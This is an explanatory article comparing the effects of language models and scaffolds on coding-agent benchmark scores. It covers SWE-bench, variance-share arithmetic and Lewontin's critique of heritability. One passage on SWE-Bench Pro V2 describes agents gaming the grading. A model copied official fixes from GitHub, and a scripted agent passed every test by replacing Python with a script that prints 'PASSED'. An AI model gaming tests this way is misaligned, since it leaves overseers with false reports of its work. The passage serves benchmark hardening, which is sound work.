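# Does the choice of language model matter more than scaffold design for software-engineering agents?

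## What a coding agent is made of and how it is scored

A coding agent is a software system that takes a description of a programming task, usually a bug report or feature request, and changes a codebase to carry it out. It consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, that reads text and writes the next command or piece of code. The scaffold is everything around the model: the initial instructions, the tools it can call, the loop that runs those tools, the rules for shortening the history when it gets too long, any retries, and any step that chooses among candidate patches. Many developers and researchers call the scaffold a "harness". The model can only produce text, so it needs the scaffold to open files and run tests.

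A published score therefore measures a particular combination of model and scaffold. How much each part contributes to the score depends on how the two work together.

### One issue, from report to patch

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete run of an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The task was a real issue from GitHub, a site that hosts many open-source projects. A user of requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, had found that the library turned the request method b'GET', a sequence of bytes, into the text "b'GET'" instead of "GET". Servers did not recognize that method and returned a 404 Not Found error.

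The scaffold first assembled a prompt from the issue text, some instructions and the current directory's name. The model replied with a few sentences of reasoning and one command, a search for the file sessions.py. The scaffold ran the search and returned two paths, one of them a leftover from a build. The model opened the other file. The scaffold returned the first 100 of its 671 lines, which did not include the faulty call. The model then searched for the function name, found it at line 428 and jumped there. Its fifth action replaced that line with a few lines that check for bytes and decode them first. The scaffold applied the edit and showed the updated file, with a reminder to check the indentation. The model then created a short test script, filled it in, ran it (the server answered 200 OK) and deleted it. The tenth action was "submit", and the scaffold then collected the difference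 between the old and new code as a patch.

A separate program, the grader, applied the patch to the repository and ran the project's tests for this issue, and all of them passed. The human developers had fixed the same line with a helper function already in the library. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent's version, which doesn't use the helper, could be harder to maintain, but this does not affect the score.

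Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give this loop a formal definition. Their experiments are on medical tasks, but the definition fits coding just as well. A scaffold is a triple of procedures (C, U, T) that runs a model on a task x. At each step t there is a state sₜ, which holds the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. While T(sₜ) = 0, the scaffold repeats:

- cₜ = C(sₜ). The context builder C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that go to the model.
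- aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ). The model, whose distribution over responses is π, produces an action.
- (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x). The action executor U carries out the action, collects the output oₜ and updates the state.

T is the stopping rule. The agent is the model together with the scaffold. The task's scoring function maps the whole run to a number between 0 and 1.

In the requests run, C was the code that cut the file to a 100-line window and replaced any output older than the last five results with a one-line placeholder. U included a linter that rejected edits that would break the file's syntax. T ended the run at "submit", and would also have ended it after $4 of model usage or three badly formatted replies in a row.

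The model's contribution is hard to isolate, even though the model appears in only one of the three lines. Its earlier actions shape every later state, so two models in the same scaffold soon receive different contexts. U may also contain model calls. When a scaffold calls the model to summarize old history, Wang and colleagues count that call as part of the scaffold, although a better model presumably writes a better summary.

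### Five scaffold designs

Scaffolds vary in how much they leave to the model. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds. They had between 0 and 37 callable tools, and their control structures ranged from a fixed script to the kind of tree search that game-playing programs use. Seven of the 13 mainly run the simple loop from the requests example. Every scaffold that lets the model choose its own tools provides some way to read, search, edit and execute code. Five designs recur in research on models and scaffolds.

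*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the agent loop with a fixed pipeline of locating, repairing and validating. The scaffold calls the model at set points, so the model never chooses the next action. To locate the fault, the model picks suspicious files from a tree of file names, supplemented by a text-similarity search, then narrows these down to classes and functions, and finally to lines. It samples four sets of edit locations and writes ten candidate fixes for each, giving 40 patches per issue. The scaffold keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, filters them with a model-written test meant to reproduce the bug, and selects from the rest by majority vote. With GPT-4o, this resolved 96 of 300 tasks, more than any open-source agent at the time, at about $0.70 per task. The generated tests were unreliable. The pipeline produced a test that reproduced the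 issue for 213 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed on the developers' own fix.

SWE-agent, the scaffold used in the requests run, is designed around the model's interface to the computer. Yang and colleagues thought command-line tools made for people suited language models poorly, so they wrote replacements. Their search commands list results only if there are 50 or fewer, and otherwise prompt the model to narrow its query. Their edit command replaces a numbered range of lines and immediately shows the result. In 2024, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench benchmark, against 3.8% for the best earlier system, which retrieved some files and had the model write a patch in one go. The earlier system used Claude 3 Opus, so this well-known comparison changed both the model and the scaffold.

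OpenHands is closer to a general platform, and people use it for interactive development as well as benchmarks. According to Rombaut, it runs the agent's commands through a small server inside a Docker container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs). It offers nine or more tools, including a web browser and one that only records reasoning. It logs everything that happens and never alters the log. When the history gets too long, one of nine interchangeable "condensers" shortens the version sent to the model, while the full log remains available for replay.

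At the other extreme is mini-SWE-agent, from the team behind SWE-agent. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. According to its page on the Python package index, *mini-swe-agent*, the model's only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. Each command runs in a fresh process, and each step adds to the end of the history. The developers say models improved so much within a year that most of SWE-agent's special tools were no longer necessary. The drawback of this simplicity, Rombaut notes, is that the program cannot shorten its history and crashes if the history outgrows what the model can read.

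Because mini-SWE-agent adds so little, it has become the usual reference scaffold, which testers run unchanged with every model to compare the models. The SWE-bench team uses it for its "Bash Only" leaderboard. It is probably not neutral, though. Models that are good at using grep and sed (standard tools for searching and editing text) have an advantage in it that might shrink in a scaffold with dedicated search and editing tools.

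Production scaffolds are the ones that working programmers use every day. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are native scaffolds, meaning that the model's developer also makes the scaffold. OpenCode is an open-source project outside the labs. These products are built around the familiar agent loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* puts a loop between user, model and tools at the core of Codex. The products add typed tools to this loop, which the model calls by filling in named arguments instead of writing a free-form command. Rombaut counts about 20 such tools in Codex and 18 in OpenCode. The tool descriptions take up room in the prompt, as do the instruction files that a project's developers can write for the agent.

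Long sessions also force production scaffolds to compress history automatically. OpenCode first blanks out all but roughly the latest 40,000 tokens (word fragments) of tool output, then has a model summarize the conversation. Codex can summarize between a user's requests or in the middle of one. Less is public about Claude Code, which Rombaut had to leave out because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without source code. Native scaffolds can be open to other developers' models. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that Codex can run any model with a compatible interface. Researchers can use this to separate the model from the scaffold.

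### The benchmarks and what a resolve rate counts

Most of the evidence comes from one family of benchmarks. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that developers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. A typical task pairs an issue of about 200 words with a codebase of more than 400,000 lines, and the developers' own fix touches about 33 lines.

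For each task, the SWE-bench team prepares a container with the repository as it stood before the fix. The agent gets the issue and the code but not the tests. A task counts as resolved, with no partial credit, if the agent's patch applies cleanly and passes every designated test. These tests include the "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the unfixed code, and usually several dozen others that check that existing behavior still works. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved, so on a benchmark of 500 tasks one percentage point is five tasks.

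SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. Professional developers vetted the tasks, with three annotators on each, because the original set contained vague issues and misleading tests (*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, 2025). Most of the 500 tasks are small. Vals AI, a company that tests models, classifies 455 of them as less than one hour of work on its leaderboard (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

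SWE-Bench Pro is the intended successor. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. The tasks require longer changes, and each has a human-written specification. Terminal-Bench, by Merrill and colleagues, tests agents on hard, realistic tasks in a command-line environment, which is a broader scope than repairing repositories.

A resolve rate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, which can reject reasonable solutions or accept wrong ones. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public Pro tasks and repaired or removed 480. In one task, the hidden test expected an application to appear as "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", so reasonable solutions failed. In another, the tests covered so little of a new caching feature that a function that always returned "false" would pass.

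Agents can also pass tasks without solving them. With internet access, one leading model copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it passed only 237 of those once the testers blocked the site. The old grader ran in the container the agent had just used, so the agent could tamper with it. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this with a scripted agent that edited no source code but got full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". Their revised version, V2, has 642 tasks, blocks all network access except the connection to the model, and grades each patch in a fresh container.

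### Scores near the ceiling

When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of its tasks. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner set of tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but scores have clearly risen. The next six models were all within two points, or ten tasks, of the leader. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

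SWE-Bench Pro V2 is already in much the same position. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolves 99.4% of its tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code resolves 99.1%, a difference of four failures against six. Dan and colleagues conclude that small differences among the strongest systems are not differences in capability. They also selected 51 hard tasks, on which results range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these do not separate the top four systems. The full benchmark still separates weaker systems from the leaders, with the weakest system they tested at 87.2%.

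An agent that already resolves 97% of Verified has 15 tasks left to gain, so neither a better model nor a better scaffold can add more than three points. If an experiment at that level finds a small effect, the effect may be small almost entirely because so few tasks remain. Experiments with weaker models or harder tasks have more room to show a difference.

The main V2 results also mix the effects of model and scaffold. Most of the Claude and GPT models ran in their native scaffolds, and the remaining models ran in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 95.6% in mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5% in Codex. These nearly equal scores do not show that the two models are equally good, because one scaffold may have helped its model more than the other did.

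## What it means for one factor to matter more

Suppose someone ran GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in both mini-SWE-agent and Codex. The four scores would show the effect of each swap, but people could still disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more, because they use "matters more" to refer to at least five different quantities. For the same four scores, the model can matter more by one of these measures and the scaffold by another.

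### Five readings of the question

The simplest reading compares two ranges, the gap between the best and worst models and the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. A buyer who has chosen neither might want this comparison, since the range is the most that a bad choice could lower the score. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies this reading to eight models and four scaffolds. After adjustment for each benchmark's difficulty, the best and worst models differ by 0.451 in raw score and the best and worst scaffolds by 0.087. The paper takes this ratio of 5.2 as confirmation that model choice dominates. However, part of the ratio may reflect the larger number of models, since larger groups tend to have more extreme members. If model and scaffold scores followed the same bell curve, the range across eight models would still be about 1.4 times the range across four scaffolds, on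 average.

The answer also depends on how one calculates the range. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. For models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. The median gap between models in the same scaffold was smaller, at 12.0. But when they fitted a formula that adds a model effect to a scaffold effect, using the 20 combinations where models and scaffolds overlap enough, the range was larger for models (47.9 points) than for scaffolds (37.6). They warn against treating these ranges as causal effects, because the submitting teams put in different amounts of effort and tuned their scaffolds to particular models.

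A variance share is the fraction of the spread in scores associated with one factor, calculated from all the scores instead of just the extremes. A benchmark maintainer might use it to check whether a leaderboard that lists only model names mostly reflects differences between models. The calculation is shown below because people misuse this interpretation of "matters more" most often.

A team that already has a working agent, with model m and scaffold s, only needs to know which of the two to replace. If B(m, s) is the resolve rate on the team's own kind of task, the team should compare the gain from the best other model it can get, B(m′, s) − B(m, s), with the gain from the best other scaffold, B(m, s′) − B(m, s). A scaffold builder makes the same comparison, except that s′ is a version nobody has written yet.

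These have to be expected gains, because the scaffold that scored best in a trial was probably also a little lucky. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks, corrects for this by choosing scaffolds on some of the tasks and measuring the gain on the rest. It compares using one scaffold for every model with using a separate scaffold for each. Which policy is relevant depends on the buyer. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), OpenCode is the best shared choice across three models, judged by how close each scaffold comes to each model's best result, but the paper recommends model-specific results for someone who already knows which model they will use.

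Agents also behave differently from run to run, so one can ask whether swapping the model or scaffold changes more outcomes than rerunning the same model and scaffold on the same tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, count the tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the median share was 13% for reruns, 13% for scaffold swaps and 26% for model swaps. A scaffold builder needs this comparison before taking credit for an improvement, and a maintainer needs it before publishing a small gap as a ranking. It does not replace the score, because a swap that wins ten tasks and loses ten others changes many outcomes but leaves the resolve rate unchanged. A swap that changes no more outcomes than a rerun could still raise the score if most of the changes were from fail to pass.

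The last measure is cost per solved task, which mainly concerns buyers. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines it as C/R, where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. An agent needs 1/R independent attempts on average to solve a task, so one that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per solution. If R is zero, the cost is infinite. The formula assumes that the buyer can recognize a correct solution. Hidden tests do this in a benchmark, but in an ordinary project somebody has to review the patch.

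*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) distinguishes researchers, who want to know which changes to a model improve accuracy, from developers, who also weigh dollar cost when choosing what to use in a product. For developers, a slightly more accurate model can be the worse purchase, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) points out. Cost also matters when choosing a scaffold. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks passed.

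### How to calculate a variance share

The following scores are invented. Three models, A, B and C, each run in two scaffolds, X and Y, on the same tasks.

| Model | Score in X | Score in Y | Average | Gain from using X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 66 | 68 | 4 |
| B | 60 | 52 | 56 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Average | 53.3 | 46 | 49.7 | 7.3 |

This is a crossed design, because every model runs in every scaffold. Analysis of variance splits each score into four parts:

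y(m, s) = μ + α(m) + β(s) + γ(m, s)

Here μ is the grand mean, 49.7. The main effect of a model, α(m), is its average minus the grand mean, which is +18.3 for A, +6.3 for B and −24.7 for C. The main effect of a scaffold, β(s), is +3.7 for X and −3.7 for Y. The interaction, γ(m, s), is whatever remains. For A in X, the main effects predict 49.7 + 18.3 + 3.7 = 71.7. The actual score is 70, so the interaction is −1.7: A gets less out of X than the average model does. (With repeated runs there would be a fifth part for the differences between runs.)

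To get the shares, square each part and add up the squares over all six scores:

- model: 2 × (18.33² + 6.33² + 24.67²) ≈ 1,969
- scaffold: 3 × (3.67² + 3.67²) ≈ 81
- interaction: ≈ 9

The total is about 2,059, so the model accounts for about 96% of the variance, the scaffold for about 4%, and the interaction for less than 0.5%.

Squaring makes the contrast between models and scaffolds look larger than it does in points. The average scores of the best and worst models differ by 43 points and those of the two scaffolds by 7.3, a ratio of about 6 to 1. The ratio of the sums of squares is 24 to 1.

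### The same scaffolds with different models

If we drop C, perhaps because nobody would consider using such a weak model, the remaining scores do not change, but the model's share falls to 78% and the scaffold's rises to 20%. We could then replace B with a new model D that is nearly as good as A and scores 71 in X and 61 in Y.

| Models in the sample | Model share | Scaffold share | Interaction share |
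|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 96% | 4% | under 1% |
| A and B | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| A and D | 6% | 79% | 15% |

Someone could report from the top row that models matter 24 times as much as scaffolds, and from the bottom row that scaffolds matter 12 times as much as models. Yet both scaffolds are the same in every row, and Model A always gains 4 points from X. A variance share describes the sample of models and scaffolds someone chose to run, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a different sample.

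Which swap gains more also depends on the starting point. A team running C in scaffold Y would gain 10 points by moving to X and 46 by switching to A, so it should change the model. A team running D in Y would gain 10 points by moving to X but only 5 by switching to A. Once it had moved to X, it would have no reason to switch to A, because D scores one point higher than A there.

Real experiments show the same sensitivity. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds on their medical tasks and divided the variance across scaffolds by the variance across models. On questions about long patient histories, the ratio was 0.64, so models varied more. With only three of the five models, it was 1.45, so scaffolds varied more. On clinical calculations, using only those three models raised the ratio from 0.18 to 0.82. For coding, *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) attributes 53% of the variance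 in ability to the model across all 166 public runs analyzed, but 81% across the 35 runs where models and scaffolds properly overlap.

The best-known claim that scaffolds matter more comes from a case close to the bottom row of the table. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does on long tasks and among frontier models of comparable strength. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Changing the scaffold moved a given model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model in a given scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance across scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance across models. By the arithmetic above, the model accounts for about 3% of the variation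 in their average scores, the scaffold for 88% and the interaction for 9%.

That result is useful to a buyer choosing among those three models. It is weak evidence about models and scaffolds in general, because how both were chosen pushes the ratio up. Zhang and colleagues picked the models because they were tightly clustered on a leaderboard, and designed the scaffolds to range from a bare loop without retries to one with self-checks, error recovery and rollback. They say they don't consider the ratio universal.

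Two analysts can report different shares from the same sample. One reason is that the interaction belongs to the model and scaffold jointly, so analysts can assign it differently. Wang and colleagues add it to the scaffold's main effect to get a "harness share", and Zhang and colleagues' thesis also groups the two. In the sample of A and D, that would raise the scaffold's share from 79% to 94%. Adding the interaction to the model's main effect instead would raise the model's share from 6% to 21%. There is no arithmetic reason to prefer either choice, so it seems best to report the interaction separately.

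Like the shares, the interaction depends on which models are in the sample. In *Harness-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash scores 4.62 points higher in the Goose scaffold than the model and scaffold averages predict. Removing Qwen3.8 from the sample reduces that difference to 1.92 points.

The other reason is the choice of denominator. Dan and colleagues analyzed whether each attempt passed or failed, for three open-weight models in three scaffolds. The model accounts for only 2.65% of the total variance and the scaffold for 0.29%, because task difficulty accounts for 32% and variation between individual attempts for 65%. The model's share is about 80% if the denominator includes only the variance from the model, the scaffold and their interaction. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw them in different places could easily think that the experiments disagreed.

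### Lewontin's argument about genes and environment

Geneticists had this dispute half a century ago. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) criticized how people used heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Many took high heritability to mean that changing the environment would do little good, notably in the debate over IQ and schooling. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) discusses the paper as part of Lewontin's long campaign against biological determinism.

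Lewontin replied that heritability doesn't measure how well an intervention would work. A trait could have a heritability of 100% in today's population, and a simple change in the environment could still alter it completely. Otherwise, he noted, inherited metabolic disorders could never be cured.

He begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show who contributed more. A coding agent is like the second case. In the requests example, the model chose to search for a function name and the scaffold ran the search, so we can't sensibly divide the lines of the final patch between them.

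Analysis of variance avoids this problem by dividing up the differences between individuals in a population, rather than the causes of any one individual's traits. Lewontin called the result "a local analysis" because it depends on which genotypes and environments are common at the time. The analysis can't show whether a small environmental share means that the trait is insensitive to the environment or only that everyone in the sample lives in similar conditions. Similarly, a small scaffold share could mean that scaffolds have little effect on models, or that the experimenter chose four scaffolds that work alike.

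He also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation, which should be impossible if the shares were separate quantities. This happens with the invented scores, where the variance of all six is about 343. If everyone used scaffold Y, the scaffold could no longer cause any variation, but the variance of the remaining three scores would be higher, at 371, because the scores of models A, B and C are further apart with Y than with X.

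Lewontin allowed that the analysis does recover a real relationship in one case, when the effects add, so that a change of environment shifts every genotype by the same amount. For agents, this would mean that X adds the same number of points to every model's score. The gain would then be the same for new models, although its share of the variance would still depend on how much the models differed. But a small interaction share is poor evidence that effects add. In the sample of A, B and C, the interaction accounts for under half a percent of the variance, yet the gain from X ranges from 4 to 10 points.

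Philosophers have since taken the criticism further. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) accepts that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population even where dividing credit in a single case makes no sense. But in another article, Northcott argues that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the strength of causes and proposes a replacement.

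Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring the distinction between effects and measurable factors. The distinction also applies to scaffolds. Knowing that scaffold X adds 7.3 points on average doesn't tell a builder which of its tools or prompts produces the gain.

Lewontin thought researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He considered this impossible for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Agent researchers can build an equivalent table of scores, since they can run any model they have access to in any compatible scaffold. Anyone who can calculate a variance share from a crossed design already has this table, which is more informative than the share.

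### Does a small share mean that work on scaffolds is wasted?

A tempting argument runs from variance shares to advice: models explain more of the variance, so effort spent on scaffolds is wasted. Written out in full, it needs at least these premises:

1. In experiments that vary both, models account for most of the variance in scores.
2. The same is true of the models and scaffolds that a particular team is choosing between.
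3. A factor with a small share of the variance can make only a small difference to the score.
4. Scaffolds that nobody has built yet would differ as little as the ones in the experiment.
5. A higher resolve rate is the only return on work on scaffolds.

Premise 1 is often true, especially when the sample includes both strong and weak models. But the experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a clear exception, so the premise needs the qualification "in this sample".

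A study's variance shares are a much less reliable guide to a particular team's choice. Most teams have already ruled out the weak models, which removes much of the variance that gave models their large share. Knowing that models accounted for 96% of the variance in a study that included C doesn't help a team choose between A and D.

Premise 3 is mistaken because a factor's share of the variance is different from the size of its effect. In the sample of A, B and C, the scaffold accounts for 4% of the variance, but every model does better with scaffold X. Model C improves from 20 to 30, which is 50% more tasks. The scaffold's share is small only because the differences between the models are much larger. Adding an even weaker model would probably shrink that share further, but X would be just as useful to people running A.

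The fourth premise is about scaffolds outside the sample, which are what builders aim to produce. A variance share provides no evidence about them, and Lewontin objected to inferring from one to cases outside the sample. Existing scaffolds may be near the limit of what a scaffold can do for a given model, but showing that would take evidence about the remaining failures, such as whether better tools or context management would have prevented them.

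Premise 5 leaves out cost. In the experiment where Dan and colleagues found a scaffold share of 0.29%, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in another scaffold, Pi. A company that spends a lot on model usage would consider that saving worth the effort.

The argument also assumes that people working on scaffolds could improve the model instead. That might be true at a company that trains models, since its engineers could do either. But most scaffold builders can't train a frontier model and will get the next one when everybody else does. Their realistic alternative to improving the scaffold is other work on their product.

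A narrower version of the argument holds. If a much better model is available at an acceptable price, and the scaffold changes under consideration would affect results no more than a rerun, the team should switch models first. This conclusion depends on the expected gain from each change, so the team does not need to calculate a variance share to reach it.

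## One scaffold, many models

The most direct way to measure a model's effect is to keep the scaffold fixed and swap the model. Researchers have done this since 2024 and have usually found large differences between models. But the size of the differences, and sometimes the models' ranking, depends on which scaffold they used.

### Comparisons from 2024 and 2025

Yang and colleagues published SWE-agent results for two models. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench and Claude 3 Opus 10.46%. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of self-contained bug fixes, they resolved 18% and 13%. The scaffold was developed for GPT-4 Turbo, which may have helped it, since Claude 3 Opus had outscored it in the older retrieval system. The two-point gap on the full benchmark probably understates how much models differed at the time, because Yang and colleagues left out others that performed poorly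 as agents, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder. Llama 3's context window of about 8,000 tokens was too small for a long session.

Putting a newer model in the same scaffold did not always improve the agent much. Xia and colleagues list three SWE-agent results on SWE-bench Verified: 22.4% with GPT-4, 23.2% with GPT-4o and 33.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Compared with GPT-4, GPT-4o solved four more of the 500 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 56 more.

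*OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that its agent solved 26% of SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% with GPT-4o and 7% with the much cheaper GPT-4o mini. The spread was larger on ML-Bench, where agents write code to run machine-learning projects. An earlier version of the agent succeeded on 76.5% of 68 tasks there with GPT-4o, 58.8% with GPT-4 and 13.2% with GPT-3.5.

Xia and colleagues ran Agentless only with GPT-4o, but other teams later ran it with more models. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists five of the results on Verified: 38.8% with GPT-4o, 42% with DeepSeek-V3, 48% with OpenAI's o1, 49.2% with DeepSeek-R1 and 50.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, Agentless itself also changed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, published with the benchmark in August 2024, reported 33.2% for Agentless with GPT-4o. The later 38.8% comes from a version that *SWE-Dev* (2025)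 labels Agentless 1.5. If the update explains the difference, it added 5.6 points, almost half the gap between the best and worst of the five models.

*Beyond Outcomes* (2026) makes it possible to compare the same models in two very different scaffolds:

| Model | Score in Agentless | Score in SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41.0 | 4.2 |
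| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.8 | 8.6 |

The largest gap between these models is 18 points in Agentless and 44 in SWE-agent. The ranking changes too, as DeepSeek V3 easily beats Qwen2.5-72B in Agentless but falls below it in SWE-agent. DeepSeek V3 can evidently write many of the fixes, because it does so when Agentless handles the sequence of steps. It presumably fails in SWE-agent because it has to choose each action itself and keep to the required format. Results from a single scaffold therefore show how well a model works in that scaffold, which may be quite different from how well it can program.

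### Thirteen months of mini-SWE-agent

The longest series of results comes from mini-SWE-agent, a short program that testers have run in roughly the same form with dozens of models dating from early 2025 to late summer 2026. These runs were not planned as a single experiment.

The SWE-bench team created its bash-only leaderboard in July 2025 because the original leaderboard could not show how language models compared. The team had built SWE-bench mainly to evaluate models, as SWE-bench explains, but the top entries had become a mixture of simple loops, retrieval systems and systems that make several attempts and review them. According to SWE-bench's launch post (2025), developers had made scaffolds complicated to work around the failings of early models, which would repeat a command that had just failed, assume that a command had never run because it printed nothing, and get the whitespace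 wrong in their edits. By 2025, AI companies were training their models to work as agents, so the team wanted to know how simple a scaffold could be and how models would compare in it.

The scaffold is minimal, but it still gives the model a good deal of guidance. The prompt that the team published in August 2025 recommends finding the relevant files, reproducing the issue, editing the code, then checking the fix and testing edge cases. It includes examples of editing files with sed. The scaffold rejected any reply that did not contain exactly one block with one command. If a command printed 10,000 characters or more, the scaffold showed the model only the beginning and end of the output.

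Claude Sonnet 4 led at the launch with 65%, not far below the 70% or so that more elaborate agents scored. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 50% and 60%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 52.8%. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led the team's leaderboard with 76.8%, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

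The September 2026 list from Vals AI has Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in mini-SWE-agent. The best score in this scaffold thus rose by 32 points in 13 months. The improvement is also clear within one developer's models. Vals AI groups the tasks by how long a human developer would need, and these are its results for four OpenAI models (leaving out a fourth group of only three tasks):

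| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 89% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's resolve rate was 13 points higher than GPT-5's on the shortest tasks and 72 points higher on the longest group of tasks shown. An experiment that used only short tasks would have found a much smaller difference between the models.

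In an August 2025 experiment, the SWE-bench team also had mini-SWE-agent pick one of two models at random before every step, with the same prompts throughout. On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini alone solved 32 and the weaker GPT-5-nano solved 16, while a mixture of the two solved 20. This is roughly what one would expect if the model's choices at each step drive the result. But a mixture of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 39, more than either alone (32 and 33). The team warns that 50 tasks are too few to represent the full benchmark, but when it alternated between these two models on all 500 tasks, the agent solved 333, again more than with either model alone. The code that picks the model is part of the scaffold, so this gain came from a scaffold change that needed no better model.

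### Did the scaffold really stay the same?

The SWE-bench team has changed how mini-SWE-agent communicates with models. Releases numbered 1.x extracted the command from the model's text, while releases from 2.x on use the tool-calling format that models learn in training. The team previously fixed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, at zero for models that allowed this, but no longer sets it. In its notes on Verified, the team warns that results from the two series are not necessarily comparable. It describes other changes as minor and says it does not tune the setup to raise scores. A further release, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026), followed in May 2026.

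Limits on steps and spending also varied. The SWE-bench team's 2025 runs allowed 250 steps and $3 per task. Vals AI does not state its limits for mini-SWE-agent, but it must have allowed more than $3 per task, because Mistral Medium 3.5 cost $4.00 per task on average. Even an identical limit can affect models differently. In SWE-bench's post on GPT-5 (2025), GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept solving more tasks until about step 100. A limit of 50 steps would have lowered Sonnet 4's score but barely changed GPT-5's.

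Another setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The SWE-bench team ran GPT-5 at medium effort in August 2025, but nine of the top ten entries in February 2026 used high effort. High effort nearly doubled the resolve rate of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on SWE-rebench, a leaderboard that uses recent tasks. A model's name can also cover more than one version. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* lists Qwen3.8-27B at 86.8% in Claude Code and a compressed version that stores its numbers in eight bits at 82.2%.

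The ten leading models in the February 2026 update also appear on the Vals AI list, which uses the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, but a different tester and possibly different settings. Each model's two scores differ by 2.1 points on average and by 3.4 at most, which is enough to reverse close rankings. Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of Opus 4.6 on one list and behind it on the other.

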